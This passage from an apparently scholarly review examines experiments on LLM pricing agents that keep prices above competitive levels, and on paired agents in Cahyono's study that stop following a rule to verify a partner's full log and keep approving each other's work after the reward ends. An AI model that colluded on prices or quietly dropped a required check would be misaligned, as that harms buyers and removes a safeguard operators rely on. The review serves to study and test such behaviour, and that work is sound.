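On another reading, more favourable to Tian, the agents did move closer to monopoly in the ordinary sense, by earning more. In the example, one seller starts out earning more than its monopoly profit. If that never happened in Tian's markets, and the distance is a simple difference (the paper gives no formula), the average distance could fall only if average profit rose by the same amount. The test of total profit might still not detect this rise if the four markets differ greatly in size. For example, if total monopoly profits were 10, 20, 30 and 40, an extra profit of 1 in every market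 would be hard to detect among the differences between markets, but subtracting each market's monopoly profit would make it visible. However, Tian describes optimisation as having little effect on absolute profits and emphasises how evenly the agents shared them, which fits the first reading better.

Steadier prices may simply come from less exploration. The basic instructions tell agents to try a wide range of prices, which takes up much of a 30-period market. The optimised guidance tells them to stop experimenting after a couple of poor results and rely more on what has worked, especially towards the end, which would also help a seller with no competitors.

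A profit measure cannot distinguish these explanations. A better report would give both sellers' prices on the price scale, recalculating the Nash and monopoly prices for each period as α changes, and include the cost to buyers.

### One text for two competitors

According to an appendix in Tian's paper, the optimiser produces generic strategies "to maximize aggregate profit" while remaining consistent with the basic instructions. The paper does not define "aggregate profit", which could mean the combined profit of the two sellers in a market or one agent's profit added up over many markets. The revision procedure somewhat supports the second meaning, because the optimiser reads one agent's record at a time and the resulting guidance is written for a single seller maximising its own profit.

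If the phrase means combined profit, the optimiser had a cartel's objective, and the high prices belong near the engineered end of the ordering introduced with the pricing instructions. Under the other meaning, the coordination is less deliberate, but the optimiser still learns from both sellers' records and sends both the same text. The experimenter therefore guarantees that the agents' instructions match, whereas in the experiments of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, two merchants might give their agents similar instructions by chance.

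The arrangement is still realistic because competing firms sometimes buy pricing software from the same supplier. Harrington points out in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a supplier may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices even without the firms' support or knowledge. So Tian's experiment may be informative about a common supplier even if it is a poor model of independent sellers who discover collusion themselves.

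Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, distinguishes firms that decide independently to use a supplier's algorithm from firms that coordinate the decision. In the coordinated case, the supplier acts like the manager of a cartel and designs the algorithm to maximise joint profit. Harrington's test is based on the average price of the firms using the algorithm, which rises as more firms adopt it if they coordinated, and does not depend on the number of adopters if they decided independently.

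An experimenter could apply the idea by giving the optimised guidance to one seller and then to both. If sellers with the guidance set high prices only when their rival has it too, the guidance works as a joint plan. The analogy is imperfect, since an LLM seller may also change its price because a rival with guidance behaves differently from one without it. But the comparison requires no new optimisation and would be more informative than another run with two identical prompts.

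### How different a held-out market can be

What a successful test in a held-out market shows depends on how much that market differs from the training markets.

| What changes | Example | What continued coordination would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | The same market with new random draws | A lucky run |
| Parameter values | New qualities, costs or α | A remembered price |
| Number of sellers | Three instead of two | A rule that works only for a pair |
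| Information | The rival's prices are hidden | Dependence on following the rival |
| Form of demand | The cheapest seller takes the whole market | Dependence on logit demand |
| Partner | A rival with different guidance | A convention private to copies of one text |

Tian's test, in the second row, changes the demand parameters but keeps the same demand formula, number of sellers, information and partner. The guidance contains no specific prices, so this is the easiest test in the table for it to pass.

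Giving sellers unequal costs would make the test harder without requiring a new formula. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) had trained Q-learning agents compete with different starting policies and learning rates, and looked for combinations in which neither agent would gain by changing its own. When both sellers had a cost of 1, these combinations reached a profit gain index of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When one seller's cost was 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing.

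Adding a seller changes both benchmarks. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) gives a Nash price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00 for three sellers in the standard market. If three sellers each charged 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, they would be about a sixth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Each seller would also face two competing prices instead of one, so the guidance about lowest, median and highest competing prices would have some meaning.

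A market with identical products is one of the most demanding tests, since the cheapest seller serves everyone and the Nash price is close to cost. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in such a market, in every combination. Of the 21 combinations without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. Their LLM agents with full price histories kept prices high in this market, so the test can be passed. But keeping a stable discount to the rival would be a poor rule for sharing the market, because the seller with the discount would get every customer.

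Hiding the rival's prices would instead test whether the high prices depend on the advice to ratchet. An agent can't follow a price it doesn't see, so if prices stayed high, they would have some other cause. If they fell, the relative rules would become a more likely explanation.

### A stronger test

The stronger test would compare several kinds of guidance in the same held-out markets. Some agents would have no guidance, and one pair would have guidance optimised as in Tian's study. In another pair, each seller would have its own guidance, optimised separately with that seller's own profit as the stated goal. Luo and colleagues used a similar safeguard. When their random draw matched an agent with itself or with its training partner, they drew again so that such pairs could not inflate the results.

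Their LLM experiments suggest that separately prepared agents can coordinate. GPT-5-mini agents with no history or strategic hints priced competitively unless play began at high prices. Other agents received a record of earlier play against either a cooperative Q-learning program or tit-for-tat. Those with the tit-for-tat record also received a hint to predict the rival's strategy. Agents with different histories came close to full collusion when they played each other. But collusion was easier in this setting because the agents had only four prices to choose from, and the highest was the monopoly price.

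As a placebo, the optimiser should also revise guidance for a seller without a rival, using the same number of markets and revisions. This seller has nobody to coordinate with, so the resulting guidance can only be about how to set prices. *EconEvals* already provides such a market. But a monopolist selling one product in the standard market would charge about 1.80, so the guidance might encourage high prices for reasons unrelated to coordination. A second placebo avoids this problem by optimising guidance against recorded prices from earlier duopoly runs, so that the seller faces competition but the rival's prices never respond to its own.

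The comparisons would separate three explanations for a price rise over agents without guidance.

| Guidance | General coordination principle | Convention between copies | Ordinary pricing skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sellers have the same optimised text | Prices rise | Prices rise | Prices may rise |
| Each has a separately optimised text | Prices rise | Little or no rise | Same change as above |
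| Both have text tuned against recorded prices | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Same change as above |

The forced price cut described earlier would then show whether a rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. The experimenter would copy a running market around period 15, hold α constant from then on, and force one agent to cut its price for one period. A forced price rise in another copy would directly test the advice to ratchet. If the rival follows the rise while α is constant, changing demand cannot be the reason. The markets should probably run for longer than 30 periods, so that prices have time to recover and few decisions fall near the end.

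The experimenter should also state beforehand what would count as failure, so that a disappointing result can't be explained away. The main outcome could be the average position on the price scale in the held-out markets, compared between separately optimised guidance and the guidance tuned against recorded prices. The claim of general coordination principles would fail if the entire 95% interval for the difference lay below 0.10 and would be supported if it lay entirely above. An interval that included 0.10 would be inconclusive. A separate condition could cover punishment. If a forced price cut increased the deviating seller's total profit over the next ten periods, the high prices would not meet the strategy standard for collusion.

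Each independent comparison, with newly optimised texts, would count as one observation. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.15, 20 comparisons would give an interval of about 0.07 on either side of the average, narrow enough to detect failure if the true difference were zero. One optimisation like Tian's takes 720 pricing decisions, so 20 would take 14,400, compared with 12,600 for a single version of the instructions in the main experiment of Fish and colleagues. The full design needs several times as many decisions, but it could still be affordable, since Garra ran a complete set of experiments with a cheaper model for about $100.

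## LLM pricing agents facing different rivals

Even if each seller has its own optimised guidance, two copies of one model share habits, such as a tendency to pick round numbers or a typical reaction to a small discount. These habits may keep prices high when the copies face each other but not when they face a different model.

Pairing unlike agents tests more directly whether shared habits keep prices high. If prices stay high, shared habits become a less likely explanation. A fall in prices is harder to interpret, because the new rival may also have different incentives. An impatient seller, for instance, has a reason to undercut anyone, including a copy of itself. These experiments pair unlike agents from the first period, so they don't test what happens when an agent's partner is replaced after prices have risen.

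### Patient agents and their rivals

Keppo and colleagues ran a broad set of such pairings with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. In each period, an agent received its cost, its discount factor, its previous pricing plan and up to 100 periods of results, but not the demand formula. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods. A full run took two to three days to compute, so each condition had only ten runs, but average prices varied little between them, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.06.

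Keppo and colleagues first checked whether the model could find known optimal prices. They gave it the demand formula with unusual parameters (*a* = 4, *c* = 3, μ = 0.1, a₀ = 1) and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the optimum. The two duopoly sellers passed in 46 and 42 of 50 trials, and a monopolist with two products passed in 48 of 50 for each product. But the formula gives a Nash price of about 3.12 and a monopoly price of about 3.15, so even a seller who charged its cost of 3.00 and earned nothing would have passed both versions. They also tested a lone seller without the formula, which settled on 1.82, about 1% from the best price. That market had the standard parameters, so the model may have either found the price or remembered it.

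| Agents | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Position on the price scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | about 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Only one sees the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
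| Patient agent and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |

Myopic agents have a discount factor of zero, so they should care only about the current period. In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic agent about 1.60. The most profitable reply to 1.65 is 1.55, which earns only 1% more than charging 1.60. A seller with no interest in coordination will therefore charge more than the Nash price if its rival does, and part of the remaining 10% may simply reflect this response.

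For unequal data, the paper offers a formula. Suppose a seller notices a rival's price cut with probability ρ and then charges the Nash price for ever. The rival gains nothing by cutting if its discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)),

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from keeping the high price and N the Nash profit. For the monopoly price in the standard market, these are 0.412, 0.337 and 0.223. The threshold is 0.40 if the seller notices every cut, 0.57 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. The agents' discount factor was 0.95, so even poor monitoring should have been enough. An agent that cannot see its rival's price can also infer a large cut from its own lost sales.

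The detailed run suggests a simpler reason for the fall in prices. The agent without rival data chose 1.60 early on, citing its lack of information, and kept to it. The other agent tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55, close to its best one-period reply of 1.53. Prices were above the Nash level because one seller held a fixed price and the other undercut it, not because the two coordinated.

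Differences in model size barely affected prices, although convergence took 458 periods instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader and the smaller one as a follower. In their detailed run, the larger model ended up charging about 1.75 and the smaller about 1.80, which gives them profits of 0.343 and 0.300. But both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate it. They also had the same instructions, so they are too closely related to show what would happen between models from different developers.

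The Q-learners are truly unfamiliar rivals, and no run with one of them converged. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learner cannot interpret an LLM's attempts to cooperate through prices. However, these Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners, and Eschenbaum and colleagues found that such agents fail to coordinate even with unfamiliar Q-learners. The failure may therefore come from overfitting to a former partner rather than from the difference between algorithms. The convergence rule also excludes pairs whose prices move in cycles, which is common among successful Q-learning pairs. For runs that did not converge, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final period, so the 2% and 8% are not comparable with the averages in the other rows.

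Keppo and colleagues repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, a patient and a myopic agent charged 2.00, and a pair with unequal data charged 2.09. They interpret this as the same pattern of weaker collusion between agents that differ, but all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925. The sellers' profit gain index is only 0.14 if both charge 2.31, compared with 0.97 if both charge 2.00. Unequal patience lowered the price, which probably made the sellers much better off.

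### A benchmark that moves with the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that groups of three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents set prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, respectively. All three percentages use the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 as the competitive level, although each additional seller lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price. The paper's demand formula gives both prices for any number of sellers.

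| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Nash price for this number | Rise over that price | Monopoly price for this number | Position on the price scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.26 |

With five sellers, prices appeared almost competitive but are 15% above the correct benchmark. The 15% is probably an underestimate, because these runs did not converge and 1.51 is again the lowest final price. Four sellers raise prices above their own Nash price by about as much as two do, but their prices are much further from the monopoly price. Whether collusion weakens between two and four sellers therefore depends on whether prices are compared with the Nash price or the monopoly price.

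Keppo and colleagues say their results largely agree with the classical view that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. But prices were higher with three sellers than with two on every measure. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, which in this market is exactly 2.00. They may have found it by searching or settled on it because it is a round number.

### Reasoning or retrieval

Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave open whether their agents reason their way to high prices or retrieve them from training data. Following the outcome standard, they argue that the implications are the same because high prices harm buyers either way. This is a good argument for a market where someone has already measured the prices.

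But the paper also draws lessons for untested markets, suggesting, for example, that limiting firms' access to competitors' data could curb collusion. If an agent has inferred from its rival's behaviour that the rival will respond to a price cut, hiding the rival's prices should weaken collusion in many markets. But hiding those prices may change little if the agent is repeating a lesson from its training text, such as that price wars ruin everyone. Its price in a new market would then depend on how closely that market resembles the ones in the text. A price of 1.80 in the standard market is consistent with both explanations, even though they lead to different predictions for other markets.

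The results are inconclusive. Prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's prices, which suggests that the agents respond to what they see. But the two myopic agents averaged 1.472, almost exactly the published Nash price of 1.473, without ever seeing the demand formula. Two patient agents averaged 1.80, which is also the price a seller of one product would charge without a competitor. Either match could be a coincidence or the result of competent search.

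It is hard to predict from one experiment how the same model will price in another. Luo and colleagues got mostly competitive prices in the standard market from GPT-5-mini agents with no history or hints, but Keppo and colleagues got very high prices from the same model. Luo and colleagues say they could not reproduce the high prices of Fish and colleagues because the older models had been withdrawn, but the result from Keppo and colleagues means this cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues gave their agents the demand formula, offered them only four prices and stopped after 50 periods. An agent with the formula can calculate the Nash price, whereas one without it has to search or rely on what it remembers. Running the experiment with and without the formula, and changing nothing else, would show how much the formula matters.

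### When firms choose their agents' strategies

In most experiments, the researcher decides which agents meet. Luo and colleagues asked whether firms would choose collusive agents for themselves. They used a meta-game in which each firm picks its agent's strategy before the market opens. A strategy combines a policy learned in advance with an adaptation rule, which determines how fast the agent changes that policy during play.

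Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and scored each of the 1,000 resulting policies on its profit with its training partner and its profit against an opponent designed to exploit it. Competitive policies earned little with their partners. Naive colluders did well with their partners but were easy to exploit, and robust colluders did well on both scores. They then combined these three types with fast, medium and slow learning, and added a randomly initialised agent that learned fast.

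They then drew one policy for each of the ten strategies, let the strategies play each other for 10,000 periods (a little over three months if firms update prices every 15 minutes), and entered the average profits in a table. Repeating this with 40 sets of policies showed which choices were stable.

When firms have equal costs, the profit gain index of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 mentioned earlier comes from two equilibria. In the higher-scoring one, both firms chose a naive colluder that learns fast. In the other, they mixed this strategy with robust colluders. Fast learning lets a naive colluder stop a new rival from exploiting it, while a robust colluder has less need to change. With only 3,000 periods, firms mostly chose robust colluders that learn slowly. Collusion also weakened when agents started with low estimates of future profit, which Luo and colleagues interpret as doubt that the rival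 will cooperate.

When firms choose from a fixed list of strategies, the resulting equilibrium is stable only against other strategies on that list. UCB agents colluded more than Q-learners when firms could choose only among UCB strategies. But a randomly initialised Q-learner was a good reply to most of these strategies, so adding it to the list changed which ones were worth choosing. The same Q-learner performed poorly against trained Q-learners.

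The LLM agents with different histories come from a smaller meta-game with six strategies, two of which were equilibria when both firms chose them. One was the tit-for-tat record with its hint, and the other was the record of play against a robustly collusive Q-learner, without a hint. Two agents with the first strategy earned 0.29 each per period (an index value of about 0.6), two with the second earned about 0.30 each (about 0.7), and a mixed pair earned 0.31 each (about 0.8). With 40 runs per pairing, these differences are too small to rank the pairings, and even in the mixed pair both agents used the same model.

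The two strategies differed more when cooperation broke down. Agents with the tit-for-tat record kept trying high prices and could restore cooperation with some rivals after a long competitive phase. The other agents quickly returned to competitive prices after a rival undercut them.

A firm gains from choosing a collusive agent only if its rival chooses one too. Against an agent with no history or hint, all six strategies earned 0.22 or 0.23, about the competitive profit. The experiment therefore shows that two firms with collusive agents may have no reason to switch, but not how both would come to choose them.

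### One model in several deployments

Rival firms can deploy the same model in different ways. Bichler and colleagues' October 2026 study of deployments mainly used Gemini 3 Flash for the two designs described earlier. The full-history agents saw the rival's prices. The summary agents saw only statistics on their own sales and profits, and every 25 or 50 periods they chose probabilities for 21 possible prices.

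Two full-history agents came close to the monopoly price in the standard market. In the market with identical products, their high prices left buyers with only 15% of the surplus, the gap between what buyers would pay and what the goods cost to make. Two summary agents moved to the Nash price in that market, which left buyers with 95% of the surplus.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the full-history agents one feature at a time in the standard market, with five runs per version. Restricting them to 21 prices, or having them choose probabilities, left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the position on the price scale. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete summary design reached 0.13. Individual runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.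 Still, like Keppo and colleagues' unequal-data condition, they suggest that what an agent knows about its rival affects prices.

Bichler and colleagues also used a short formula to imitate the summary agents that revised their choices every 25 periods. The formula keeps much of the previous price distribution, gives more weight to prices that recently earned well, and rarely tries higher ones. Without modelling the rival, it predicted the agents' final prices in new runs with an average error of 0.02, on a scale from 0.10 to 0.36. A simple search rule therefore accounts for much of the agents' behaviour, at least in this deployment.

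Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with a summary agent that could update every period, in the market with identical products. They call the resulting pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one agent holds the price up while the other sells beneath it. Cost was 0.10 and the price ceiling, which was also the monopoly price, was 0.36. When both agents saw each other's prices, the full-history agent stayed at the ceiling over the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched it two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and took 66% of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, the average market price was 0.26 and prices moved in cycles, but the summary agent still took 71% of the profit.

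Buyers paid far more than the competitive price in both runs, even though the sellers differed and earned unequal profits. But each of these results comes from a single run, as do those with more sellers. Markets with three agents of mixed types ended near the Nash price, three full-history agents averaged 0.26, and four reached the ceiling. As in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, adding a seller did not always lower prices.

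### LLM agents against simple pricing rules

The least similar rivals in the study were short programs that could not interpret anything. One raised its price by a step after a sale and lowered it by a step after a period without one. From the third period, a full-history agent matched this program's price. Sellers with the same price share the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and by period 21 both prices were at the ceiling.

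Each seller made 130 per period at the ceiling, but the LLM agent could have averaged about 185 by staying one step below it, because the program would then have alternated between losing every customer and tying. The agent did not find the most profitable reply to a very simple rival, so a habit of matching high prices is at least as plausible an explanation for its behaviour as careful strategic reasoning. The run also shows that an LLM can keep prices high with a rival that responds predictably, even if that rival does not understand it.

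When the program's response was partly random, high prices were less stable, and the LLM agent took a larger share of the profit. The LLM agent took most of the profit against a program that always undercut the last price.

LLM agents also easily beat slow-learning algorithms. Bichler and colleagues matched LLM summary agents with four such algorithms, including UCB, for 2,000 periods and ten seeds each. The LLM agents earned 71% to 72% of total profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. On their own, such algorithms need 100,000 to ten million periods to settle near the Nash price.

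Full-history agents lost this advantage against some algorithms that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these algorithms, coin betting, priced one or two steps below the LLM agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the LLM agent stopped holding its price up, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

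## Removing the reward or replacing a partner after collusion has formed

Firms and regulators usually discover coordination only after it has begun, and experiments with people suggest that removing the original cause may not end it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let groups of four sellers exchange messages for the first part of an experiment, then disabled the messages, and the sellers went on colluding. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from physics for effects that outlast their cause.

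In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono looked for the same effect in LLM agents. The agents in the main experiment approve each other's work rather than set prices.

### A rule that the agents cannot satisfy

The setting is a joint-task game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), in which two agents play a series of episodes and remember all of them. In Cahyono's version, each agent tests a short Python function in every episode and records whether it has a bug. The agents then send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, which records every tool the partner used. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long for the messages, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting.

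The reward favours acceptance. Every accurate verdict earns 10 points for each of the two agents. If both did their work correctly, they earn 20 points each when both accept and nothing when both reject. After each episode, the agents also learn from the program whether their verdicts were right. In a sample episode that Cahyono prints, both agents earn no points and learn that both verdicts were wrong, evidently because each had rejected correct work, as the rule requires.

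An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of trajectories (complete series of episodes) across ten models. It began either with an open agreement in the messages or with one agent privately deciding to relax the rule. Their trajectory measure, which Cahyono adopts, counts a trajectory as collusive if it contains at least one collusive episode, so the share of collusive episodes could be much lower than 94%.

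### Adaptation or collusion?

Whether this behaviour counts as collusion is debatable. The agents' instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so an agent that accepts is disobeying. But the feedback marks obedience as a mistake, and an agent that learns from its feedback will eventually stop obeying.

It is also unclear who is harmed. The operator pays for accurate verdicts and gets more of them when the agents accept a summary. But the operator loses a safeguard, because anyone who sees an approval will assume that the other agent has read the complete log. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of LLM agents, defines collusion as forming a coalition that pursues secondary goals and degrades the joint objective. Accepting a summary fits this definition if the joint objective is a verified verdict, but not if it is an accurate one.

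*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Cahyono's pilot with GPT-6-Luna provides some evidence about secrecy. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Agents with a collusive history accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet none of their 60 answers to the auditor was untrue. They also rarely accepted wrong work when the partner admitted that it might be wrong (2 of 27 cases).

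The payoffs also cast doubt on whether the agents are coordinating. Both always earn the same number of points, so, unlike sellers in a duopoly, neither can gain by letting the other down and there is no defection to punish. Each agent could come to accept summaries independently. Cahyono thinks the behaviour starts as a reasonable adaptation and becomes a problem when it persists after the reward has stopped.

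### Saving a history and changing one factor

Cahyono let pairs of agents play with the reward until both had accepted in the same episode twice, then saved their whole memory. Several continuations started from each saved history, one unchanged and the others with a single factor altered. Most lasted five episodes. As in Tran and Yu's copied markets, all continuations of a history share its past, so differences in how the pair came to collude cannot explain differences between the continuations. The continuations also have the same upcoming tasks.

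The study used 15 histories from each of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and both agents in a history used the same model. The study contains 1,325 runs, but a comparison within one model has at most 15 independent observations. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
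| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, one partner replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one partner replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both partners replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward continues, unexplained penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
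| Reward continues, penalty with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |

In 150 episodes per model, pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted. Pairs whose reward had stopped both accepted much more often for every model, and the claim of persistence is based on this difference.

The smaller differences are harder to judge. Cahyono compared continuations with an exact sign test, which counts how many histories went up and how many went down and ignores those that did not change. The notice lowered mutual acceptance in eight of the 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, with a p-value of 0.11, which implies that two went up and five stayed the same. This result is too weak to establish that the notice had an effect, but it does not rule one out. For the other two models, most histories stayed at 100% whichever continuation followed. The audit message lowered acceptance in three Gemini histories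 and evidently raised it in none, giving a p-value of 0.25. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six histories must change for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The penalty also did not remove the incentive for mutual acceptance. An agent lost 10 points each time it accepted work without the complete log, which only cancelled the 10 points it earned for an accurate verdict. It still gained 10 points when its partner accepted. Two agents who both accepted sound work therefore earned 10 points each, while two who both rejected it earned nothing. The fact that mutual acceptance continued under this penalty is therefore not evidence that it would continue without the incentive.

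### A new partner

Cahyono replaced a partner by wiping one agent's memory and letting it continue under the same name. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, while the wiped agent never accepted. When Cahyono notified the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents of the replacement, they again accepted in 73% of their verdicts, and they mentioned the replacement in none of the 146 reasons they gave.

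Unlike the Q-learning agents of Eschenbaum and colleagues, the LLM agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence from any partner. An agent that keeps accepting the work of a partner who always rejects its own is not exchanging favours, so much of the behaviour was an individual habit that two agents happened to share, rather than coordination. The partner still had some influence. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted in 88% and 100% of verdicts with their old partners, and the rate fell after the replacement in 12 of 15 histories for each model.

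People reacted differently in the market experiment in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion* (Chowdhury and Crede, 2020). Groups of three sellers had ten periods in which they could agree on a price, and then the experimenters removed the option. The sellers went on to collude tacitly, but not when they were matched with strangers. The payoffs may explain the contrast better than any difference between people and LLMs. Only sellers with the lowest price made sales, so a seller who kept a high price while a stranger undercut it earned nothing, whereas an agent that accepts alone in the joint-task game loses nothing.

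When the reward continued, mutual acceptance came back in many runs with one experienced agent. It occurred at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively, with two fresh agents. DeepSeek pairs met this threshold in every run even when both agents were fresh.

Cahyono concludes that replacement recreates collusion, but for GPT-6-Luna, much of the difference in mutual acceptance between mixed and fresh pairs arises because each mixed pair already includes an experienced agent that usually accepts. The experienced agents accepted in 75% of verdicts. Newcomers paired with them accepted in 40%, which is not significantly different from the 31% for fresh agents paired with each other. Multiplying the two agents' rates gives mutual acceptance of 30% for the mixed pairs and 10% for the fresh pairs, close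 to the 33% and 12% in the table. Gemini newcomers did change their behaviour, accepting in 49% of verdicts instead of 22%, with a higher rate in 13 of 15 histories.

Cahyono also used newcomers from a different model. Mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 such runs, and in all six combinations of models it returned more often than it arose between two fresh agents. It returned significantly faster in only two of the six.

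### What the memory has to contain

Once the reward had stopped, wiping both memories ended mutual acceptance in every history. This result was almost certain in advance, because a model's weights do not change during play. An experienced agent can therefore differ from a fresh one only in the text it receives, and fresh agents without a reward reject. Removing one part of that text at a time is more informative, as Cahyono did after stopping the reward without notice.

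| Part removed from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between the agents | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Private reflections | 66 | 100 | 90 |

GPT-6-Luna needed the messages and the reasons to collude, while DeepSeek could apparently work out how to collude again from whatever information remained. Deleting only the agents' private notes would therefore change little.

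In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited the agents' memory to the most recent episodes. With two episodes of memory, mutual acceptance stopped at once. With five, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it never occurred in episodes 6 to 10. With the full record, it continued at 72% throughout. The habit lasted only while the agents could remember being rewarded for it, and remembering more recent unrewarded acceptances did not sustain it.

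Remembering more can also make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. They report that cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80. Other declines were slight, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in a game about trust.

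Liu and colleagues then kept the record in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The content of the record therefore mattered more than its length, and agents tended to match the behaviour they read about, whether defection or cooperation. This also fits a simpler account, in which a language model continues whatever pattern is in the text it is given.

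### Repetition

To check whether agents were merely repeating themselves, Cahyono cut each history just before the first mutual acceptance, leaving a record of mostly rejections, and then changed the rule to permit verdicts based on a summary. If they were, they would have kept rejecting, but 29 of 30 first verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 30 of 30 with DeepSeek and 29 of 30 with Gemini were acceptances.

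The control rules out blind repetition, but it doesn't rule out an agent that repeats its last verdict until an instruction gives it a reason to change. Such an agent would pass the control because the new rule gives it that reason. It would also keep accepting after the reward stops, because the notice about the reward says that the rule is unchanged. The control is weakest for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average.

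Running the control in reverse would be a better test. Agents would first play without a reward under a rule that permits summaries, so that they build up a history of unrewarded acceptances. The experimenter would then restore the strict rule. If the agents kept accepting, repetition alone could produce the persistence that Cahyono found. The pilot with limited memory suggests that GPT-6-Luna agents would return to rejecting, but it includes only five histories.

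Cahyono's second argument against repetition comes from removing the original cause. The agents received a notice that complete logs now fitted through the channel, and Cahyono made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents with a collusive history accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work, Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45, and fresh agents accepted none.

These agents were clearly still reading the evidence. It is less clear whether they had returned to the rule, because an agent that judges by whatever evidence it has would also reject faulty work once a complete log exposed the fault. To test this, the experimenter could repair the channel but have the partner send a convincing summary instead of the log. An agent that had returned to the rule would insist on the log.

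The selection of histories probably exaggerates persistence, as Cahyono acknowledges, because all of them come from pairs that began to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs may stop colluding more easily. The effect of the notice also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of testing code, both accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in only 1 of 25 after an announced one. These numbers come from five histories, but they are a reason not to treat the 56% as a general property of the model.

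### Two markets that gave no usable test

Cahyono also tried the design in two markets with GPT-6-Luna and reports that it failed in both. These attempts are the study's only evidence about agents that set prices.

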